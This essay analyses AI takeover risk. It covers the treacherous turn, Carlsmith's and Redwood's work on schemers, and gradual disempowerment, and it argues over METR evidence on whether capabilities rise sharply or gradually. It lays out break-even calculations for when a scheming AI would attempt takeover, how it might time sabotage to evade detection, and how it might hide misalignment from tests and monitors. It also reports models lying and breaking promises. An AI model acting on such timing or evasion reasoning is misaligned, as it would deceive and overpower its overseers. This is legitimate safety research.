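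Collier has a point, because the more continuous AI progress is, the more relevant earlier lessons should be. But the lesson might be that safeguards keep failing in new ways, which would be relevant but not very helpful. Collier answers that many safeguards have also worked. She admits she was careless about the differences between kinds of fast progress, and says she would agree with a book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance of disaster. She mainly disputes the claim that disaster is certain, and gradual progress is a better argument against certainty than against serious risk.

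Like Sotala, Collier thinks that what an AI can do depends on the world as well as on the AI. Designing a deadly organism, for example, might require many slow experiments however clever the designer is. She expects a wide range of capability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks what happens in that range will depend on how people respond.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turn a similar point into a general policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. A disaster requires a capable AI to gain power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly see little hope of stopping a highly capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure it would use that power well. Narayanan and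 Kapoor would rather limit its power through restricted permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They expect organisations to require a system to do well on less important work before trusting it with anything consequential.

If they are right, nobody needs to find the capability level at which AI becomes critical, because people decide step by step how much power to hand over. This plan has the same weakness as the ten-dollar loan, since a scheming AI would also do the less important work well. A capable AI might also take power that nobody gave it, for instance by breaking into other computers. Barak thinks turning intelligence into power this way is difficult, while Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would find it easy. If Yudkowsky is right, restricting permissions delays the critical threshold only until an AI can get around the restrictions.

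### The 2026 reassessment of *AGI Ruin*

About four years after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a writer on the forum LessWrong reviewed how well its 43 points had held up. The writer still agreed with most of them, including the point that an AI able to take over has options that a weaker one lacks, but was much less impressed by the argument as a whole.

A central complaint in the reassessment concerns distributional shift, the difference between the conditions in which developers train a system and those in which people use it. The writer grants that aligning GPT-5.4 is harder than aligning GPT-3, but argues that GPT-3's alignment methods don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only need methods that carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and so on. The writer also objects that phrases such as "far out-of-distribution" and "sufficiently powerful" make the gap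 sound impossible to cross but don't specify its size. Yudkowsky had expected many problems to appear together after a sharp gain in capability. The writer saw no such gain by April 2026, although AI was already doing a lot of work in AI research.

The reassessment credits Christiano with better predictions. In 2022 he expected developers to train AIs on many short tasks, and AIs to speed up fields such as software engineering by working closely with people. The writer accepts that step-by-step deployment could still be a false promise. Whether it works depends on how powerful a system developers can build before their methods fail, which *AGI Ruin* does not estimate.

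Commenters answered that equal steps in capability need not bring equal steps in risk. One illustrated this with the shape of the ReLU function. Suppose AI starts at −50 on some scale and moves up by one each month, and the risk stays at zero until AI passes zero and then rises. Fifty harmless months would give no warning that the next step, of the same size, would bring risk. The example shows that a threshold can go unnoticed when steps are small, but not that the real risk has this shape. Even if it does, developers who could measure their position on the scale would know they were getting close.

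Another commenter pointed out that each step also makes a potential opponent smarter. Building stronger safeguards doesn't help much if the opponent learns from each one how to get past it. The same commenter thought the record of small steps was mixed. OpenAI's o3 model had been prone to lying, and some Claude models had swung between flattering their users and arguing with them. These failures were minor, but they count against the idea that developers handle each shift smoothly.

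In the most damaging reply, a commenter said Anthropic's own reports showed that it was becoming less able to justify its confidence in its models' alignment, because its checks relied on the models lacking the skill to hide misalignment. The reassessment's author hadn't read the reports but said this seemed very possible. If the commenter is right, steps of the same size become more dangerous over time, because developers know less about the model's alignment after each one.

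The two sides also disagreed about how much weaker AIs can help. According to the reassessment, developers can train models for specific safety tasks, such as reviewing records of another model's behaviour for signs of deception. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that developers can't make a model much better at such tasks without making it better at nearly everything else. He added that training works best on tasks with easily checked answers, which favours programming over the conceptual research he thinks alignment needs. Preparing with weaker AIs might therefore hasten the danger more than it helps people defend against it.

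Christiano's record doesn't settle the matter either, because someone can be right about how AI will develop over four years and still be unsure whether the next few will be gradual. A commenter reported that Christiano had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%. By "slow" he means that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

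### Losing control without crossing a line

Gradualists usually assume that people who see a problem will be able to do something about it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had already described how people might gradually lose that ability. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure, but many things people care about are hard to measure. A police force might tell its AI systems to reduce reported crime and make citizens feel safer. At first the systems would do this by preventing crime, but as they became more capable, they might do better on both measures by hiding failures and discouraging complaints.

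Companies, governments and investors would all make similar mistakes. People would notice some of these mistakes and try to correct them, but would judge the corrections by measurements too. Human reasoning would gradually lose influence to systems that are better at pursuing easily measured goals. Christiano says there may be no moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives ordinary people influence even where they have no vote. If AI does most of the work, that influence weakens, and people are left with formal controls such as elections and property rights, which may not hold up on their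 own.

Proponents of this view point to states that live on oil revenue as evidence. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work often has less reason to listen to them. The comparison supports the mechanism, but not the claim that it always outweighs other influences. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. It is much less clear whether democracies would do as well if AI replaced soldiers and officials in addition to tax revenue.

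The losses could also reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff with AI may have more money to lobby for looser rules, and AI-written media may make the change seem natural. Each person can be acting sensibly, since a firm that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that does. This could happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone, unlike in Carlsmith's correlation DSAs.

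One objection is that if AIs do what their users want, people could ask them for warnings and for help in reversing the trend. Kulveit and colleagues answer that, under competition, an AI may serve its user perfectly while the users together produce a result that none of them wanted. Better advice wouldn't automatically solve this, just as a fisherman who understands overfishing still has a reason to catch the next fish. But it might help people negotiate and enforce agreements, so the outcome depends on whether AI improves cooperation faster than it weakens people's bargaining power.

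The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an overwhelmingly powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. A society could survive each of these alone, but one that has lost trust in its news and government will find it harder to respond to a large cyberattack, for example. Her account relies more on a final shock than that of Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a process that could leave people permanently powerless without a collapse.

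### Whether a slow process has a point of no return

A slow process can have a last moment when people could stop it, even if nothing unusual happens then. For example, a fishing fleet that takes slightly too many cod each year will eventually leave too few for the stock to recover. There is a last season in which a ban would work, though that season's catch looks much like the one before.

Such a moment isn't quite a critical try, because one failure need not rule out another attempt. A commenter under the 2026 essay made the same point about an approaching asteroid, which is better described as a time limit. People who see it early enough can send one mission, learn from its failure and send another. Gradual disempowerment looks more like the asteroid, because people can try a new law and, if it fails, try a tax or a different government. But each failure may leave them with less influence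 for the next attempt, so they have a limited number of tries and don't know how many.

Another commenter proposed treating this as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system on course. A system is lost once it drifts faster than its controller can correct it. Suppose AI causes eight serious social problems a year, and institutions can at first fix ten. If growing dependence on AI cuts the number they can fix by one each year, they keep up for three years and fall behind in the fourth. The backlog may then weaken them further. The point of no return comes around the fourth year unless someone can slow the AI or strengthen the institutions.

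People could be unable to give up AI and still be able to control it. They can't realistically give up electricity, for example, yet they regulate it. In an exchange about whether people could still abort a dangerous project, a commenter imagined a computer virus, run by a language model, that nobody could remove without searching the planet for infected computers. Such a virus would be permanent but not necessarily fatal. For gradual disempowerment, the point of no return has to be the loss of people's ability to change how society uses AI.

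Christiano's 2019 essay describes a version of this point that is easier to define, a threshold in how much society depends on AI. In its second scenario, some AI systems have learned to seek influence, and society comes to depend on so many of them that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war or natural disaster might then start a chain of failures. Barak similarly concedes that AIs deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure could cause unlimited damage, quite possibly extinction, if they all turned malicious at once.

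The accumulative view therefore still has a critical threshold, but places it in society rather than in the AI, where it is probably blurred and even harder to find. Alignment would also be less useful as a defence, since every system might be doing what its user asked. It could still matter after the threshold is crossed, because people who could no longer take power back themselves might still regain it if the AIs were willing to return it.

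### What would change each side's mind

Barak says he would move closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view if there were evidence that AI systems had crossed a threshold into behaving completely strategically, or if a new method could reach any level of intelligence without more computing power. A clear failure of the kind he doesn't expect should also move him, such as an alignment method that worked on several generations of models and then stopped working after a modest step in capability.

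Kokotajlo has said he would be more hopeful if there were repeated incidents in which an AI schemed against its developer, took over a data centre or won the trust of the company's leaders, and was then caught and shut down. If such incidents came before any AI could succeed at taking over, people would have several chances to learn how to control AIs of that strength, but he doesn't expect them. The Hugging Face break-in partly fits this description, but the agent didn't take over its own developer's data centre or win the trust of the company's leaders.

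Either of two results would substantially change the expectations of another of Barak's critics, though perhaps not their overall view. The first is developers getting today's models to almost never fail on alignment tasks within their abilities, so that they practically never lie in their reasoning or delete a user's code, for example. The second is humans fully understanding GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Barak's co-author also expects a failure rate near zero from models that have learned to recognise tests, so understanding a model's internal workings would be better evidence because it relies less on the model's behaviour.

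Developers could also test how much carries over from one model to the next by predicting, before they train each new model, how well their existing alignment methods will work on it. A long record of accurate predictions would support Barak, while frequent surprises would support his critics. The record could never include a model with a real chance of taking over, so Yudkowsky could always say that the next step is different. To treat the evidence fairly, he would need to say which feature of that step makes it different, and how large a change in that feature earlier methods have already handled.

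Evidence about gradual disempowerment would come from how society changes as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how much economic and political influence people keep. Their fears would look exaggerated if countries relied heavily on AI but their governments still answered to voters and had withdrawn AI from some important job after deciding it was doing harm. Those who trust people to correct their mistakes would have reason to worry if large majorities kept voting for such a withdrawal and no government managed to carry it out.

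## Whether an AI's decision to act makes the threshold sharp

Gradualists expect an AI's failures to grow with its abilities. But an AI that could choose when to attempt a takeover might behave well until an attempt looked worthwhile. A commenter under Barak's post gave an example. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once the chance reaches 23%. Its developers see 22 days of good behaviour and then an attempt on day 23, even though the AI's abilities changed no more that day than on any other.

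### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this pattern the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, begins with driverless trucks and military drones that sometimes cause deadly accidents. Engineers make them smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox. It behaves better the smarter it gets, so they let it out, and it turns on them. Their evidence of its good behaviour was accurate, but they collected all of it when cooperating was the best strategy even for an AI with bad aims.

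Bostrom warns against picturing this too narrowly. An AI might accept being switched off if it expected its programmers to give the next one similar goals. It might even break down in a way that misled them into trusting their next design. In another of his examples, the AI isn't deceptive at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it does so by being helpful until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A test for hidden plans would have found nothing before then, because there were none.

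In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith explains why weakness encourages cooperation. Power is harder for a less capable system to get, keep and use, so the system has more reason to accept what people give it. A new skill can change a system's behaviour without changing its aims, just as someone who learns to hack into bank accounts may start to consider thefts that weren't possible before.

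### The break-even chance of success

A short calculation shows when an attempt becomes worthwhile. Let S be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt, and W the value of waiting. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. This equals W when p reaches the break-even chance:

p* = (W − F)/(S − F)

As long as the AI prefers success to failure, it has reason to act rather than wait when its chance of success, p, is above the break-even chance, p*. Suppose it values success at S = 100, failure at F = 0 and waiting at W = 22. The break-even chance is then 22%, so an AI whose chance of success is 1% on day 1 and rises by one percentage point a day first has reason to act on day 23. The units are arbitrary, since only the relative sizes of the gaps between the three values matter.

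This rule also accounts for alignment. If the AI values waiting at least as much as success, no chance of success is high enough to make it try. An AI that cared about people might be like this because it would regard its own takeover as a bad result.

Carlsmith breaks down the three values in his 2025 essay on power-seeking. S depends on how much an AI wants power (ambition) and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (inhibition). F depends on its failure aversion, and W on its satisfaction with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue. In his example, an employee could steal $10 million from her company but would have to go on the run, and she has an even chance of getting away with it. By the rule above, she steals only if her present life is worth less to her than the average of success and failure. The company could therefore prevent such thefts by paying employees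 better, punishing thieves more heavily or hiring people with stronger consciences.

Punishment stops deterring the AI as success becomes nearly certain. If failure were ten times as bad for the AI as success is good (F = −1,000), the AI with W = 22 would still act on day 93. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk seem simple because they assume an AI that could take over very easily. Such an AI can ignore the cost of failure, and it has so many routes to power that it can probably find one it doesn't mind taking. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough for it to act. For a weaker AI, one has to argue about all of its values and its chance of success.

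### How much warning an attempt would give

The value of waiting affects when the AI acts and how likely people are to survive the attempt. The table keeps S = 100 and F = 0.

| Value of waiting (W) | When the AI acts | Chance that the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Day 6 | 94% |
| 22 | Day 23 | 77% |
| 80 | Day 81 | 19% |

The change in behaviour is equally sudden in all three cases, but the risk of takeover jumps from zero to 6% in one and to 81% in another. People would probably survive the attempt on day 23 and would then know that the AI was misaligned, although the commenter under Barak's post thought they would get no more chances to learn after day 22.

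An AI might value waiting at only 5 if it expected its developer to replace it soon with a model that had different goals, or at 80 if it was content to let its successors act. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, and that only GPT-8 will be able to escape. GPT-6 gains from GPT-8's escape only if GPT-8 has similar goals. GPT-8 could have similar goals because similar training produces them, or because GPT-6 influences the training of GPT-7, which then influences GPT-8. To exert that influence, GPT-6 would have to know how to pass on its goals and do so under continual monitoring.

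*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that an early model could arrange this. If the developer failed to give the model the goals the developer wanted, the model may also fail to give its successor the goals it wants, especially since it has to work in secret. A model that wants power for itself would also gain nothing by passing on that goal, because the successor would seek its own power rather than the model's. Both points suggest that many early schemers would have a low W.

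But a low W doesn't guarantee a warning. In Redwood's story, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q finds security holes in its data centre but sees no promising way to use them to take over. It quietly sabotages some safety research but never attempts a takeover, and its more capable successor does take over. In terms of the table, a model with W = 5 acts on day 6, but if its developer retires it on day 5, nobody learns that it was misaligned.

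Redwood suggests offering such a model a deal. The developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the model's interests, and in return the model would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and help make later models safe. The model's commitments are essential because simply making it more content to wait would postpone its attempt until it was more likely to succeed. The model also has to believe that the developer will pay. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies theories of war to conflict between AIs and people, argues that both sides would find it hard to make credible promises.

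### The risk of waiting

Waiting is valuable partly because the AI can try later, so W depends on its future chances. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could make a dozen before its trainers corrected it, or 10⁷⁰ if it played along and eventually joined a takeover. It would play along even if the takeover were very unlikely, whereas an AI that wanted only one paperclip might as well make it now.

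Even a very ambitious AI should wait if its chances of a successful takeover are poor now but it expects an 80% chance later, because its W is then 80% of S. With S = 10⁷⁰ paperclips, the rule would favor an immediate attempt at very poor odds if W were only 12, but the prospect of a later takeover makes W far larger than that.

An AI's main reason not to wait forever is that people might shut it down first. Suppose that being shut down is worth nothing to the AI and has the same probability each day. The AI should act once the extra percentage point of success it would gain by waiting another day is no longer worth the risk of shutdown. With a daily risk of 15%, it should act on day 6. With a risk of 4.2%, it should act on day 23, and with 1.23%, on day 81. Replacing models quickly could therefore make a misaligned one act while it is still weak, provided that its successor doesn't share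 its goals.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a related choice. An AI earns one unit of reward at each step until people shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability per step. It can instead give up a set amount of reward once to take over, after which nobody can stop it. An AI that values each step's reward 1% less than the last, and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, would give up to about 49 units to take over. If both figures are 10%, it would give up only about 3.7. If both are 50%, it wouldn't take over even if the required amount were zero, because taking over uses a step in which it could have earned reward.

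This model also has a sharp threshold, but it can't produce a treacherous turn. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that what the AI would lose by taking over never changes, so the AI gains nothing by waiting and either acts immediately or never does. He acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI grew more capable. He also finds that peace can't be stable with an AI that would lose nothing by taking over, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first. An AI that expected this would have even more reason to act soon.

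Other formal work models the delay that Saklakov leaves out. The LessWrong wiki page *Treacherous Turn* lists a toy model by Stuart Armstrong and a small simulated world by Michaël Trazzi. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies a player who builds up trust and then exploits it, against opponents who learn from counts of past moves. It defines a "deception bonus" as the extra payoff from playing this way instead of honestly. The best plan can be computed when the game or the opponent's memory is small, but in general even approximating the best payoff against one standard type of learner is computationally intractable. An overseer who only counts days of good behaviour can therefore be exploited, but an AI might also misjudge when to strike.

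### Many copies and imperfect judgement

The argument so far has assumed a single AI that knows its own chances. A rough calculation supports Barak's view that, with many copies running, people would catch some of them. Suppose a lone copy has a 20% chance of taking over, and each of 1,000 copies will act if it estimates its own chance at more than 50%. If their estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, any given copy is very unlikely to act, but there is about a 74% chance that at least one will. Its attempt would probably fail and warn people of the danger.

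That result depends on the copies making independent mistakes. Copies of one model share their weights, so whatever leads one to overestimate its chances may mislead the others too. If they all made exactly the same mistake, either all of them would act or none would, and the chance that they acted would be only about one in 740. Acting together could give them a much higher chance of success than 20%.

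Differences in what the copies want would also make the change more gradual. If different instructions or surroundings gave them values of W spread evenly between 0 and 100, the share of copies willing to act would rise by one percentage point a day, as fast as the chance of success. The sudden turn on day 23 would happen only if the copies wanted and believed nearly the same things.

A sharp threshold also requires the AI's behaviour to follow from a plan. Carlsmith points out that an AI has to consider a rogue plan, let the plan govern its actions and keep to it for long enough. A model that had misaligned aims in some conversations but not in others might reveal them long before an attempt to go rogue made sense.

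Experiments show that models' honesty can change a great deal with the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had groups of AI agents announce what they would do in six simple games, and measured how often they broke their word. GPT-5.2 broke its word in 96.7% of trials of a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but in only 15.3% of trials of another game, Weakest Link. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in Weakest Link, but did in 61.9% of trials of a game about volunteering. Good behaviour under one set of incentives is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under another. But the paper compares different games, so it can't show whether a model's behaviour would change suddenly as its chance of success rose. Broken promises also weren't always selfish. Llama agents often announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

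An AI's mistakes about its own ability affect both when it acts and how likely it is to succeed. If an AI that would have acted on day 23 overestimates its chances by 15 percentage points, it acts on day 8 and will very probably fail. If it underestimates them by 30 points, it waits until day 53, when it has a better than even chance of succeeding. The AI that underestimates its chances would put people in more danger, and they would go longer without seeing any sign of it.

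### Smaller misdeeds

Barak expects lesser failures to come before any takeover. An act such as stealing computing power or sabotaging research has its own break-even chance of success. Suppose undetected sabotage would raise the value of an AI's prospects from W = 5 to 6, while detection would reduce it to zero. The sabotage is worth attempting only if the AI is more than 83% sure of getting away with it. If undetected sabotage would instead raise the value from W = 80 to 82, and detection would still reduce it to zero, the AI would need to be almost 98% sure.

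Strategic AIs would therefore choose the misdeeds that people were least likely to notice, and the more an AI had to lose, the more careful it would be. But the risk of being caught grows with each act. An AI that committed 20 independent acts of sabotage, each with a 90% chance of escaping notice, would have only a 12% chance of hiding them all. If each act had a 98% chance, the AI would have about a 67% chance of hiding them all. Barak's argument therefore works well for AIs that misbehave often, but less well for those that can wait.

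Barak's co-author warns that detecting misdeeds could also make later ones harder to see, because companies have a commercial incentive to train against them without fixing the cause. The co-author adds that companies may tolerate some misbehaviour from a model that is useful enough, citing OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as examples. People might then see the lesser failures that Barak expects without treating them as warnings.

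A system can hide its behaviour from a test without planning to. Carlsmith's 2022 report describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to vary their behaviour at random, so that some of them still passed. The organisms had no plans or beliefs, but deleting those that reproduced faster in the test favoured those that behaved differently when tested. Training a language model is a different process, so the experiment shows only that this kind of hiding is possible.

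### Ability, belief and behaviour

The word "sharp" could describe an AI's ability to take over, its belief about that ability, or its behaviour. In the 23-day example, ability and belief rise smoothly together and only behaviour changes suddenly. Barak's evidence that capabilities have grown continuously therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change in what an AI does. A sudden betrayal also wouldn't show that the AI had just become much more capable.

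Definitions of the treacherous turn differ on this point. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the turn occurs when the AI determines that it has enough power to overcome human resistance, so the turn depends on what the AI believes. According to LessWrong, the AI turns when it can pursue its true objective "without risk". That would be close to day 100 in the example, whereas an AI following the break-even rule might accept a large risk of failure.

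An AI's belief about whether it could take over can jump while its ability to do so rises smoothly. A model may never have considered taking over, and then work out in an afternoon that it has a 60% chance of succeeding. It might also discover a weakness in its data centre that had been there for months. Another commenter under Barak's post worried that monitors could miss one short thought in which a model decides not to think about takeover because it can't win yet. Ability can also jump before the AI knows it, for example if an engineer gives it access to a powerful system.

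Developers could try to exploit a gap between an AI's estimate of its chances of success and its real chances. The commenter who proposed the 23-day example imagined a cautious company that used tricks and extra security to make the AI overestimate its chances by five points. The AI would then act on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. The company would still be taking a considerable risk, though somewhat less than on day 23. If it contained the attempt, it would also need a way to make the AI behave well when its real chance was above 23%, and the commenter didn't know of one.

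The AI's ability matters most for the first-critical-try argument. People were already relying on the AI's motives on day 22, when it had a 22% chance of success. A sudden change in behaviour therefore doesn't make the critical threshold sharp, but it does mean that people could pass the threshold well before the AI's behaviour gave them any reason to think so.

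## Whether dangerous capabilities grow suddenly or gradually

In the 23-day example, the AI's chance of taking over rose by one percentage point a day. Some writers instead expect the ability to take over to jump, so that one model has almost no chance and the next would probably succeed. Developers would then have no models in between to learn from, and Barak's plan of using lessons from earlier models to make each new one safe might fail even if no AI hid anything.

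### The sharp left turn

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that an AI that became capable enough would very probably keep improving until it was a superintelligence. He didn't think the level required was much above human. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely do it if von Neumann could think at high speed, read his own source code and test altered copies of himself. Yudkowsky was less sure about lower levels, though he allowed that the process might start below human level. He also thought that weaker AI might improve a lot just from more computing power. If that improvement led straight into self-improvement, the two would look like one leap.

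Nate Soares's version doesn't depend on self-improvement. His 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* predicts a "sharp left turn", when some team's AI begins to generalise so well beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the world more or less alone. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection worked continuously and never selected for rocket engineering, yet it produced a species that landed on the moon and far outdoes every other animal in flying speed, altitude and cargo.

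Soares expects alignment to fail at the same time. Apes evolved hunger and sexual desire, which led them to reproduce. Their descendants kept these desires after becoming clever enough to reason about reproduction, and invented condoms. Similarly, an AI that learned to let its operators switch it off while playing video games might stop letting them as its skills spread to new fields. According to Soares, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking because good reasoning has a common logical structure. But good reasoning can serve almost any goal, so he sees no comparable tendency for training to give an AI its makers' goals.

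The argument relies heavily on evidence from one species. Soares lists some replies he has heard but doesn't argue against them at length. One is that natural selection was not an intelligent designer, and another is that humans owe their lead to culture, which AI would join rather than invent. His claim about alignment is also open to dispute. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. The review traces part of the disagreement to how much people supervise the AI and how much the AI does on its own, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

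Christiano gave the best-known case for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anybody builds an AI that is extremely good at some job, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and even the worse one would be valuable. He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. AI developers do select for useful skills, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution passed over. There is a market for many of the skills an AI would need to take over the world, such as programming, planning and persuasion, though not for the ability to take over the world itself.

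Continuous progress can still be very fast. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, expects rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months. Christiano's forecast is consistent with his earlier position, since AI could pass through every intermediate level and spend only a few weeks at each.

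### Emergent abilities

For a while, language models seemed to provide direct evidence of jumps. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They compared five families of models by the amount of computation used in training. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at about 10²³ operations. On a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM succeeded with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations of training.

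Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. They then had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong symbols per answer fell smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough metric.

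Partial credit can reveal progress that is hidden when only fully correct answers count, so it is useful for warning. But some real tasks are all or nothing. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, so for an attacker who gets only one guess, a jump in the rate of fully correct answers is a jump in the chance of getting in.

Later work suggests that some jumps don't come from the metric. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. For some skills, the runs fell into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that didn't. As the models got larger, the chance of learning the skill rose smoothly, but any one series of models could still show a sudden breakthrough. A company that trains its largest model only once would see any breakthrough but not the gradual change in the odds.

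Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling one improvement a leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount, as a degree does on a thermometer. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. *General capability* also notes that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less.

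### Fifty steps in a row

Long tasks can also make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of them have to go right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability r then completes the task with probability r⁵⁰.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
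| 95% | 8% | About 14 |
| 99% | 61% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | About 693 |

In tests of the whole task, one model would nearly always fail and the other would usually succeed, although the second is only four percentage points more reliable on each step. Evaluators who measured reliability on the individual steps would be able to anticipate the change.

The ability to correct mistakes has a similar effect. If a model gets 5% of steps wrong but then learns to notice and repair four in five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps end in an unrepaired error. Its chance of completing the task rises from 8% to 61%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before.

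Real failures are not this independent. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran an agent based on GPT-5 several times on each of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always passed about a third and always failed another third. A model that fails a task every time probably lacks some particular skill, and if many tasks depend on that skill, gaining it could turn those failures into successes at once. The calculation therefore explains how a jump can be an illusion, but it does not rule out a real one.

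### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more long tasks and found faster growth, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 (uncertainty range 107 to 161 days).

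Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
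| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Which model appears to make a big jump depends on the success rate used to measure the horizon. At 50%, the big jump is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, whose horizon is more than twice as long. At 80%, Opus 4.6's horizon is only modestly longer than Opus 4.5's, and the big jump comes with Mythos Preview.

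The intervals are also very wide. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its limit was. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* stresses the opposite danger, that a model could be a year ahead of the trend without the data showing it. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours, including its estimate for Mythos Preview, are unreliable with that set of tasks.

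The trend is much more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months on different tasks, close to METR's, but gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. We can therefore be fairly confident that progress has been fast and roughly exponential over several years, but not that any one model departed from the trend.

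Equal steps on this scale also needn't be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 and look like a sudden jump.

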